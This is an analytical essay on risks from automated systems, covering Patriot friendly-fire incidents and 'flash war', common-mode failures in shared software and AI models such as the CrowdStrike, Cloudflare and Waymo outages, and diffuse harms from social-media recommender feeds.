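At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how several weaknesses combined:

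- **Classification.** The Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features. Its criteria covered many missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.
- **Identification.** The battery sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification system.
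- **Communication.** The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio link through another battery and could not see the full picture of the airspace.
- **Time.** The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required a person to approve each launch. The crew approved this one, following their rules of engagement. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a missile.

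Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody died. The two allies were in a feedback loop, each reacting defensively to an apparent threat from the other, and the radar lock provoked a real attack of the kind the battery was there to repel.

On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Scharre, after the loss of the Tornado commanders had ordered batteries to stay on standby so that they could not fire automatically. This battery then falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but it was in auto-fire mode, so it launched at once. Investigators never established why the missile hit the F/A-18.

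The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three shortfalls. The identification system performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share enough information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, it faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

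Those proportions explain much of the danger. If the software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms while detecting nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the targets it identified would be friendly. The same software would look almost perfect in a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft.

### Scharre's argument and the "flash war"

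Paul Scharre, a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws a more general lesson from the Patriot. He compares weapons that need a person's approval for each target with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves. A person will not prevent every mistake, as the Tornado crew's deaths show, but can stop the weapon from repeating it. He therefore asks how much damage a weapon could do before anyone can intervene. In simplified form,

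wrong attacks ≤ the smaller of (ammunition) and (attacks per minute × minutes until someone intervenes)

Suppose a faulty weapon carries 16 missiles and fires two a minute. It can launch six if its operators need three minutes to notice the fault and stop it, or all 16 if they have lost contact with it. Scharre also considers the power of each shot and the weapon's range, so a small armed drone is less dangerous than a bomber even if both are fully autonomous.

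The F/A-18 case complicates Scharre's comparison. He counts a human in the loop for both shootdowns, but the operator in this one did not realise that "ready" meant "fire", so human approval provided little protection beforehand. The damage was probably limited because people could stop the battery afterwards, which also supports his view that the time until intervention matters more than the formal mode of control.

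Scharre extends this concern from one weapon to two opposing forces, a danger he later calls a "flash war". One side's drone might fire by mistake, the other side's defences might respond automatically, and the exchange might grow before either government understands what started it. Opponents will not share their software in advance, and if one side's behaviour is predictable, the other can exploit it, for example by provoking an attack on the wrong target. A stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, but Scharre points out that war has no referee to call a time-out. The extreme case is nuclear early warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of five American missiles was false.

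The comparison with markets has weaknesses. A trade takes microseconds and costs almost nothing to repeat, whereas a missile takes time to arrive and each side can run out of them. Many military exchanges would therefore grow more slowly than the Flash Crash and leave more time for a telephone call. No war has started this way, so the argument rests on reasoning and analogy. But the consequences could be irreversible, and the 2003 incidents happened even though the allies involved shared codes, flight procedures and a wish not to shoot each other, all of which enemies lack.

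### The case for automatic defence

Refusing to automate can also kill people. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers, compared with three deaths in the 2003 shootdowns. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful.

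If many missiles or rockets arrive at once, a crew may not be able to approve each shot in time. This is the strongest argument for automatic point defence, meaning weapons that protect a ship, base or other small area. These weapons can also be fairly easy to contain, because they have a short range, stay near the people supervising them and attack incoming projectiles.

Even here, people can often keep a role. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, tracks its targets automatically and marks areas around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person checks each target and presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre favours this arrangement because the software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person may notice something the software's designers never considered.

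### Were these accidents normal?

Scharre treats the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disagrees, at least in part. His *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns to decisions that the US Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, made years earlier. The Army and Raytheon used the "waterfall" method of software development, in which the customer sets the requirements first and the people who will use the system try it only near the end, when serious changes are slow and expensive.

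Ding's evidence is strong for the Tornado shootdown. Tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the problem or covered it in training. The 1991 failure is an even clearer case. It came from a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Engineers had written a fix but had not treated it as urgent, because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it. Ding accepts that Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 shootdown better, since the false missile came from an interaction between radars that developers would have struggled to predict.

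Ding also describes a success from August 2021, when the US Air Force used planning software from its own development unit, Kessel Run, to schedule flights out of Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded the program, developers worked with its users and fixed it within 12 hours. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the program planned flights and did not control weapons, and Ding notes that it covers only one mission.

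His explanation is largely compatible with Perrow's, since poor development can produce a system that is needlessly complex and leaves operators no time. But his remedy is incomplete when the danger comes from a rival. Patriot crews could have told Raytheon that the identification system was unreliable, but nobody can ask an enemy's crews how their software will respond, and the enemy may change it after the first encounter.

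### Rules on autonomous weapons

In the United States, the main rule is a 2012 Defense Department directive, revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Because it is a department policy, it is easier to change than a law.

*Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should set a legal minimum for human involvement. It describes a department moving to adopt AI at "wartime speed" while Congress moves more slowly. It argues that the most urgent problem is the use of modern AI in a wider range of operations than earlier autonomous weapons. A C-RAM battery that guards one base is easier to contain than software that picks targets across a whole campaign,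 even if a person approves each target.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's 2026 review conference. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, and no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

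Requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers had a minute to decide and little information. Limits on where a weapon can operate, for how long and with how much ammunition depend less on anyone's judgement in the moment. Scharre thinks militaries could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully under such limits, such as against military vehicles in areas without civilians. The limits would also cap what one side's weapon could add to an exchange with a rival, even if nobody could predict how the rival's weapons would react.

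## One system deployed everywhere

The trading programs and missile batteries in the previous section did damage by reacting to each other. Copies of one program can fail together without interacting, because they share a flaw and meet the same conditions. One self-driving car that stops at a broken traffic light delays a few drivers. If 800 such cars stop across a city on the same evening, they can block the streets that ambulances need.

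In a common-mode failure, many units fail at once because they share a component, a design or a model. Barriers between the units do little to prevent this because the fault is already in every unit, rather than spreading from one part to the next as in a grid cascade.

### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s, nuclear engineers developed a simple way to include shared causes in their calculations. In the beta-factor model, each unit fails with probability *Q*. A fraction β of those failures has a cause that strikes every unit at once, and the rest are independent. For two units,

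chance that both fail ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

Suppose *Q* is 0.001. If all failures are independent, β is 0 and both units fail together with probability 0.001², or 1 in a million. If β is 0.1, the probability is 0.0001 + 0.0009², or about 1 in 10,000. Joint failure is therefore about 100 times more likely when a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Adding a third unit would reduce the probability that all units fail together to 1 in a billion if failures were independent, but would leave it at about 1 in 10,000 if β were 0.1.

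The same arithmetic applies to a fleet. If 1,000 robots each have a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, one fails per day on average, whatever β is. If failures are independent, the chance that ten or more robots fail on the same day is about 1 in 10 million. With β = 0.1, the chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day is 1 in 10,000.

The model is crude because real shared causes often affect only some units. But for design faults in identical software, β could be close to 1. Identical copies give the same wrong answer to the same input, so they fail separately only when they run under different conditions.

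### Programs that different people wrote

One way to reduce β is to have several people write the same program independently and go with the majority result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project. The researchers then ran every version on the same million test cases.

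Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. The shared faults all appeared at both universities, so having the same teacher does not account for them.

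Voting among three different versions would still have prevented about 95 per cent of failures. The published counts imply that an average version failed about 700 times, while a vote among three randomly chosen versions would have lacked a correct majority about 37 times. If the errors had been independent, that would have happened about once, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk more than thirtyfold.

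Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A company that relies on separate versions to protect lives therefore cannot confirm by testing that they are independent enough.

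### Shared errors in AI models

AI models from different companies also tend to be wrong about the same things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as possible reasons.

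Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that such figures depend on how much agreement one should expect anyway. If some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail on them together without sharing a flaw. This problem is especially large with forecasts, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Even two perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors, so the result is weak evidence that the models share a defect. But Knight and Leveson point out that when programs fail on the same input, the reason doesn't matter in operation. A second model is a poor backup if it fails on the same days as the first.

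Using more copies of one model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents bet on the answers to questions. The errors of agents that used the same model had an average correlation ρ of about 0.68. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

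The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. These experiments all used language models. Narrow models that companies train on their own data may have less in common.

### When a more accurate model leaves everyone worse off

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a formal analysis of algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each user and still reduce overall welfare, because its errors are correlated.

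A small example shows how this can happen. Firms A and B each want to hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is any good. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's interviewers recognise the good applicant 70 per cent of the time, and a screening program does so 85 per cent of the time. Whoever fails to recognise the good applicant ranks that person last. Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

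| | B uses interviewers | B uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| A uses interviewers | A 45.5%, B 45.5% | A 40%, B 55% |
| A uses the program | A 55%, B 40% | A 42.5%, B 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5 per cent chance of hiring the good applicant, down from 45.5 per cent when both used interviewers. The chance falls because the second firm now repeats the first firm's mistake, whereas its interviewers sometimes spotted the applicant the first had overlooked. The good applicant's chance of being rejected by both firms also rises, from 9 to 15 per cent.

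The loss would disappear if the program were right more than 91 per cent of the time. A shared model can therefore be worth having, but only if it is accurate enough to make up for losing the second opinions it replaces.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, but it sent small files describing new attack patterns to all its customers at once.

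CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new detection feature from February 2024. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The first four pattern files that customers received worked for the same reason. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that needed the 21st input. Its checking tool approved the file because the tool was also written for 21 inputs. Computers that received the file tried to read a value that did not exist, and crashed.

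CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the file disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines. Customers could run an older version of Falcon as a precaution, but the file affected February's version and every later one.

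Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to start them in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days later. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than 2 million hours. One crash is a minor problem for an IT department, but thousands at once in the same organisation are an emergency because the same few technicians have to fix them all.

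### Cloudflare, November 2025

The CrowdStrike file contained no AI, but a similar failure at Cloudflare began with the input to a machine-learning model. Many websites use Cloudflare's network to deliver their pages and block attacks. The model estimates whether each visitor is a person or a bot, and it needs a file listing the features it uses. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

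On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features, which crashed the software that routes traffic. The outage affected X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services, according to the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes.

At first only part of the database had the change, so good files alternated with bad ones and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, partly because their status page, which ran on separate equipment, happened to fail at the same time. They needed about three hours to stop the bad file. Some of the tools they needed depended on Cloudflare's own security products and were therefore hard to reach.

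Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software. It received the same bad file as the newer version but did not crash. Instead, it gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots also blocked real people. Websites that did not use the score were unaffected. Running two versions therefore limited the damage.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare were both careful with program code but much less careful with data files. Being less careful with data is a particular risk for AI, because a company can change a model's behaviour by sending it new data without changing the code.

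### Warehouse robots

In June 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot (The Robot Report, *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot*, 2025). It also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating the robots. Amazon has more than 300 sites and expects DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by 10 per cent.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, tests only how well four model designs predict robots' movements over the next 60 seconds. The test used a week of data from seven warehouse floors, held out of training. The paper presents routing as a later use and notes that hundreds of robots sharing a floor can produce congestion and deadlocks.

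A bad prediction at one warehouse could cause a traffic jam there, but Amazon could send the orders from another site. The Ocado fires likewise each stopped one building. But if all sites ran the same model and an update made robots block one another, no other site could take over. A sudden change in demand before a holiday could also expose a weakness in the shared model at many sites on the same day. The harm would still mostly be late parcels, so a failure at every site would probably be tolerable unless people urgently needed the goods.

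### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

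Such a backlog can grow quickly. If ten employees each answer one request a minute and eight requests arrive per minute, the cars hardly wait. If a blackout raises the arrival rate to 15, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last to join will wait 15 minutes.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. It said some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo's cars at least 63 times. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and apologised for the disruption at a hearing in March 2026.

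*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency acknowledges that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

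Stopping to ask for help is sensible for one uncertain car, but the whole fleet shared the same remote staff, so the safeguard became a common point of failure. Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. Other conditions have stranded groups of its cars since then. Dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

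### One good system or many poor ones

A shared system may still be the safer choice. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, notes that Waymo's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. A city that banned robotaxis because they can all fail on the same evening, which human drivers rarely do, might have more serious crashes over the year. A shared system also lets the company correct a mistake in every car at once.

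Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for units to fail together. If 1,000 companies each run their own software, which fails on one day in 100, an average of ten companies have a failure each day. If they all switch to one system that fails on one day in 1,000, the average drops to one, but all 1,000 companies fail on the same day, about once every three years. If each company's failure always costs £1,000, the switch cuts the average total cost from £10,000 a day to £1,000. The switch raises the average cost only if each failure costs more than ten times as much when all the companies fail at once.

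A tenfold increase seems unlikely for late parcels. It is more plausible for hospitals, because a hospital whose computers fail can normally send patients to a neighbour, but not if the neighbour's computers have failed too. Even where the shared system does better on average, people who could not survive its worst failure may reasonably prefer the mediocre software.

### Staged release, diversity and local fallback

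In a **staged release**, a company sends an update to a small group first and checks for problems before sending it to everyone else. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the computers and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged release for its pattern files and given customers more control over when they receive them. Security companies want to move fast because attackers do, but Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concedes that near-instant changes are rarely necessary.

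A small trial only catches faults that appear soon after installation. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well in smaller outages, so a trial with a few cars would probably have found nothing wrong. To find that kind of weakness, a company has to simulate requests from the whole fleet at once.

**Diversity.** The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so organisations that used a mixture of systems kept some machines running. Cost has been the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. But if one language model writes them all, they may share more mistakes than the students' programs did. A company could also split its fleet between two models, so that a fault in one stops only half the fleet. It would have to maintain both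 properly, or the second would become another poor system.

Each unit can keep a local fallback, a simpler way of working for when the shared system fails. By May 2026 Cloudflare had changed its software so that servers reject an unreadable file and keep using the last good one. If they have no good file, they let traffic through, so websites may receive more bots, which is usually better than receiving no visitors. A warehouse could similarly keep basic routing rules on its own computers and run more slowly for a day.

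A fallback also has to work when every unit needs it at once. Pulling over may meet this requirement if there is enough kerb space, but waiting in the road for a remote employee does not. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with stricter requirements for larger fleets. Aguirre's tiers don't adjust for fleet size, so one robotaxi and 10,000 belong in the same tier, and the number of copies matters only if the safety case covers it.

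## Small harms to many people: recommender systems

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. It could cause diffuse harm, a large total made up of effects too small to notice in any single case. This harm can build up over several years while the system works exactly as its designers intended. It could affect far more people than a sudden common-mode failure, such as hundreds of robotaxis stalling on the same evening, which is easy to notice.

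The software that orders a social media feed is narrow. It sorts the posts a user could see, and it cannot open a valve or move money. The worst it can do in one step is put a bad post at the top of someone's screen.

### One step of feed ranking

Platforms choose posts largely by predicting which ones will earn views, clicks, viewing time and other engagement, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, explain. For each post, the software estimates what the user will do, combines the estimates in a weighted score and shows the highest scores first. A simple version might be

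score = 1 × chance of a click + 10 × chance of a reply + 0.01 × expected seconds of viewing

The table applies this formula to three invented posts. The last column, which the formula does not use, shows the share of users who would say they were glad to have seen the post.

| Post | Click | Reply | Viewing | Score | Glad to have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at a political party | 15% | 5% | 25 seconds | 0.90 | 20% |
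| Friend's holiday photos | 20% | 1% | 20 seconds | 0.50 | 70% |
| News report | 10% | 0.5% | 15 seconds | 0.30 | 50% |

The formula ranks the insult first, although users like it least and click on the photos more often. The insult leads mostly because of replies, and the formula gives an angry objection the same weight as a friendly comment. This could happen even if every prediction were accurate, because engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what users value, and in this case high engagement doesn't mean that users value the post.

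Designers could rank the photos above the insult by adding the last column to the score with any weight above 0.8. But users click constantly and rarely answer surveys, so a platform has much less data for predicting what they will be glad to have seen than for predicting what they will click.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared tweets selected by the engagement-based algorithm of Twitter (now X) with the newest tweets from accounts each user followed. After reading the algorithm's selections, users tended to feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. They did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

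The audit's 2023 preprint lists the accounts that gained and lost most. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times among the first ten in each timeline under the algorithm, and those of the news agency Reuters appeared 518 fewer times. Musk owned the platform, so engagement may not be the only reason for his gain. But *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across many accounts. Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often.

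### A tiny effect on a billion people

Suppose a change to a feed lowers every user's wellbeing by 0.01 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, so nobody would notice a hundredth of one. Suppose also that wellbeing follows a normal distribution, and that people more than two standard deviations below the original average need help. The change raises the share of users who need help from 2.28 to 2.33 per cent, which is about 545,000 more people among a billion users.

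A trial would struggle to detect this. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding an effect, researchers need roughly

people in each group ≈ 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

which gives 160,000 people in each group for an effect of 0.01.

Facebook provides a real example of the same arithmetic, with a benefit instead of a harm. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment that sent 61 million users messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US congressional election. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, or one in 1,000 recipients. They also led another 280,000 to vote indirectly, through the influence of close friends. Measuring only the direct effect on recipients would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

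### Why the other criteria miss it

A recommender feed looks safe on most of the properties in the earlier sections. The coupling is loose, because harm to one user doesn't cause harm to the next. The largest loss from any single ranking decision is usually trivial. The harm takes months or years, which leaves plenty of time to respond, but nothing triggers an alarm.

The harm also has no clear victim. In the example above, about 23.3 million people end up below the threshold, and 22.8 million would have been there anyway. None of them could tell whether the feed had pushed them below it.

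To estimate the harm from a feed, multiply the average loss per user by the number of users. The worst single loss is misleading because the harm is spread in small amounts across many people. This differs from warehouse fires, where the average loss was a poor guide because it hid a rare disaster.

Reversibility is harder to judge. Engineers can restore an old ranking formula within minutes, but users may already have changed their opinions, their habits or the accounts they follow.

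### Experiments on political attitudes

Most of the large experiments measure affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate both feelings on a scale from 0 to 100.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed what some Facebook and Instagram users saw. One experiment reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. Other experiments in the series replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one or removed reshared posts. They also found no effect on polarisation, although the chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms.

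*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking of a feed affected how people felt about the other party. The researchers recruited 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a browser extension, so they did not need the company's cooperation. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Northeastern University reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

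Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so a 2-point change equals more than three years of growth. This comparison overstates the result, because the national change has lasted, while the experiment measured a change over ten days.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 points in the gap between the two parties. Users with the alternative rankings spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.32 minutes more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences,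 so a less divisive feed may not be better in every way.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the most informative about persistence. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, their chance of holding a positive view of Ukraine's president fell by 7.4 percentage points. Switching the other users from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

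Turning the algorithm off did not undo the shift to the right. That persistence matters for diffuse harm, though the shift is not a harm in itself and people will judge it according to their politics. Gauthier and colleagues think the shift lasted because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts then appear in the chronological feed too. People switched to the algorithm ended up with 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than people who had stayed on that feed.

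### Where the experiments conflict

This could explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost the algorithm, since they had used it for years. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings within ten days on a platform where most users already had the algorithmic feed. They targeted hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed changes everything and may remove some harmful posts while adding others. Facebook is also less political than X. And people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that no survey captured, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge.

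The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Changing the amount of hostile content people see can slightly change how they feel about the other party, but there is much less evidence that the standard algorithms have made users more polarised than a chronological feed would have.

Trials like these cannot measure what happens when a whole society uses a feed for ten years. Effects might accumulate, or people might get used to the content and stop reacting. Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for individual users to adjust, since people respond to changes in a platform over about three months.

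The study did not test how writers would adjust. Someone who earns a living from insults has no reason to stop because 1,000 people on a platform of a billion see fewer of them, but might write something else if everyone's feed changed. Milli and colleagues make this point about the Meta experiments, which could not detect whether ranking changes what people post. The control group in a trial also reads posts, watches politicians and talks to friends that the algorithm has already influenced, so comparing the two groups cannot reveal an effect they share.

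### The sceptical view

*The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* places the research in a tradition that finds the media have "minimal effects". Political misinformation is a tiny part of what people see on social media, and Americans rarely share it. A survey that followed American adults in 2016 found no clear relation between using Facebook and holding false political beliefs. On this view, critics blame feeds for divisions that have other causes.

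Nobody has shown that feeds are a main cause of polarisation. Small effects still add up across a billion people, but this supports the case against social media less than critics sometimes suppose, because benefits add up too. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines a trial from the 2022 French presidential election with earlier trials in which people deactivated their accounts. Leaving Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations on average, but people who left also knew less about the news.

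A null result is also ambiguous. If a trial can only rule out effects larger than 0.03 standard deviations, a harm or a benefit of 0.02 is still possible. Either would be important across a billion people, but that scale doesn't help determine which is real.

### Young people's mental health

The trials of political attitudes provide little evidence about teenagers. Participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues averaged about 50 years old, and those in the trial by Stray and colleagues were all adults. Neither experiment found a significant effect on wellbeing. The deactivation studies did, but they tested leaving Facebook altogether, so the benefit might have come from better sleep or more time with friends rather than from avoiding its ranked feed.

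An average can also hide severe harm to a small fraction of users. Suppose a feed with a billion users lowers the wellbeing of one in 1,000 of them, or a million people, by a full standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is a drop of 0.001 standard deviations, and by the formula above a trial would need 16 million people in each group to detect it.

### What courts and regulators have found

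In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a related verdict in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

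A jury in a case like this decides whether a company is legally responsible for one person's injury, normally on the balance of probabilities, and doesn't estimate the platform's average effect on teenagers. The verdict and the null results can both be right, because a product with no measurable average effect can still injure a particular child.

A larger case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Four states were suing under their consumer protection laws, and 29 states accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). A state could win on the data claim without proving that any child became ill.

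Eight days later, Meta and 51 attorneys general announced a settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval. It would resolve the states' case without a verdict, but other claims, including those of school districts, would continue, according to Education Week (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the settlement's terms. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. They could choose a non-personalised feed, and Meta could not show them like counts. An independent auditor would check compliance. Most of these terms reduce exposure instead of correcting the ranking, which is sensible when nobody knows exactly how the harm occurs.

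The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including autoplay and infinite scrolling, breached the Act (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok, which could be fined up to 6 per cent of its parent company's global turnover, called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, *Addictive design*, 2026).

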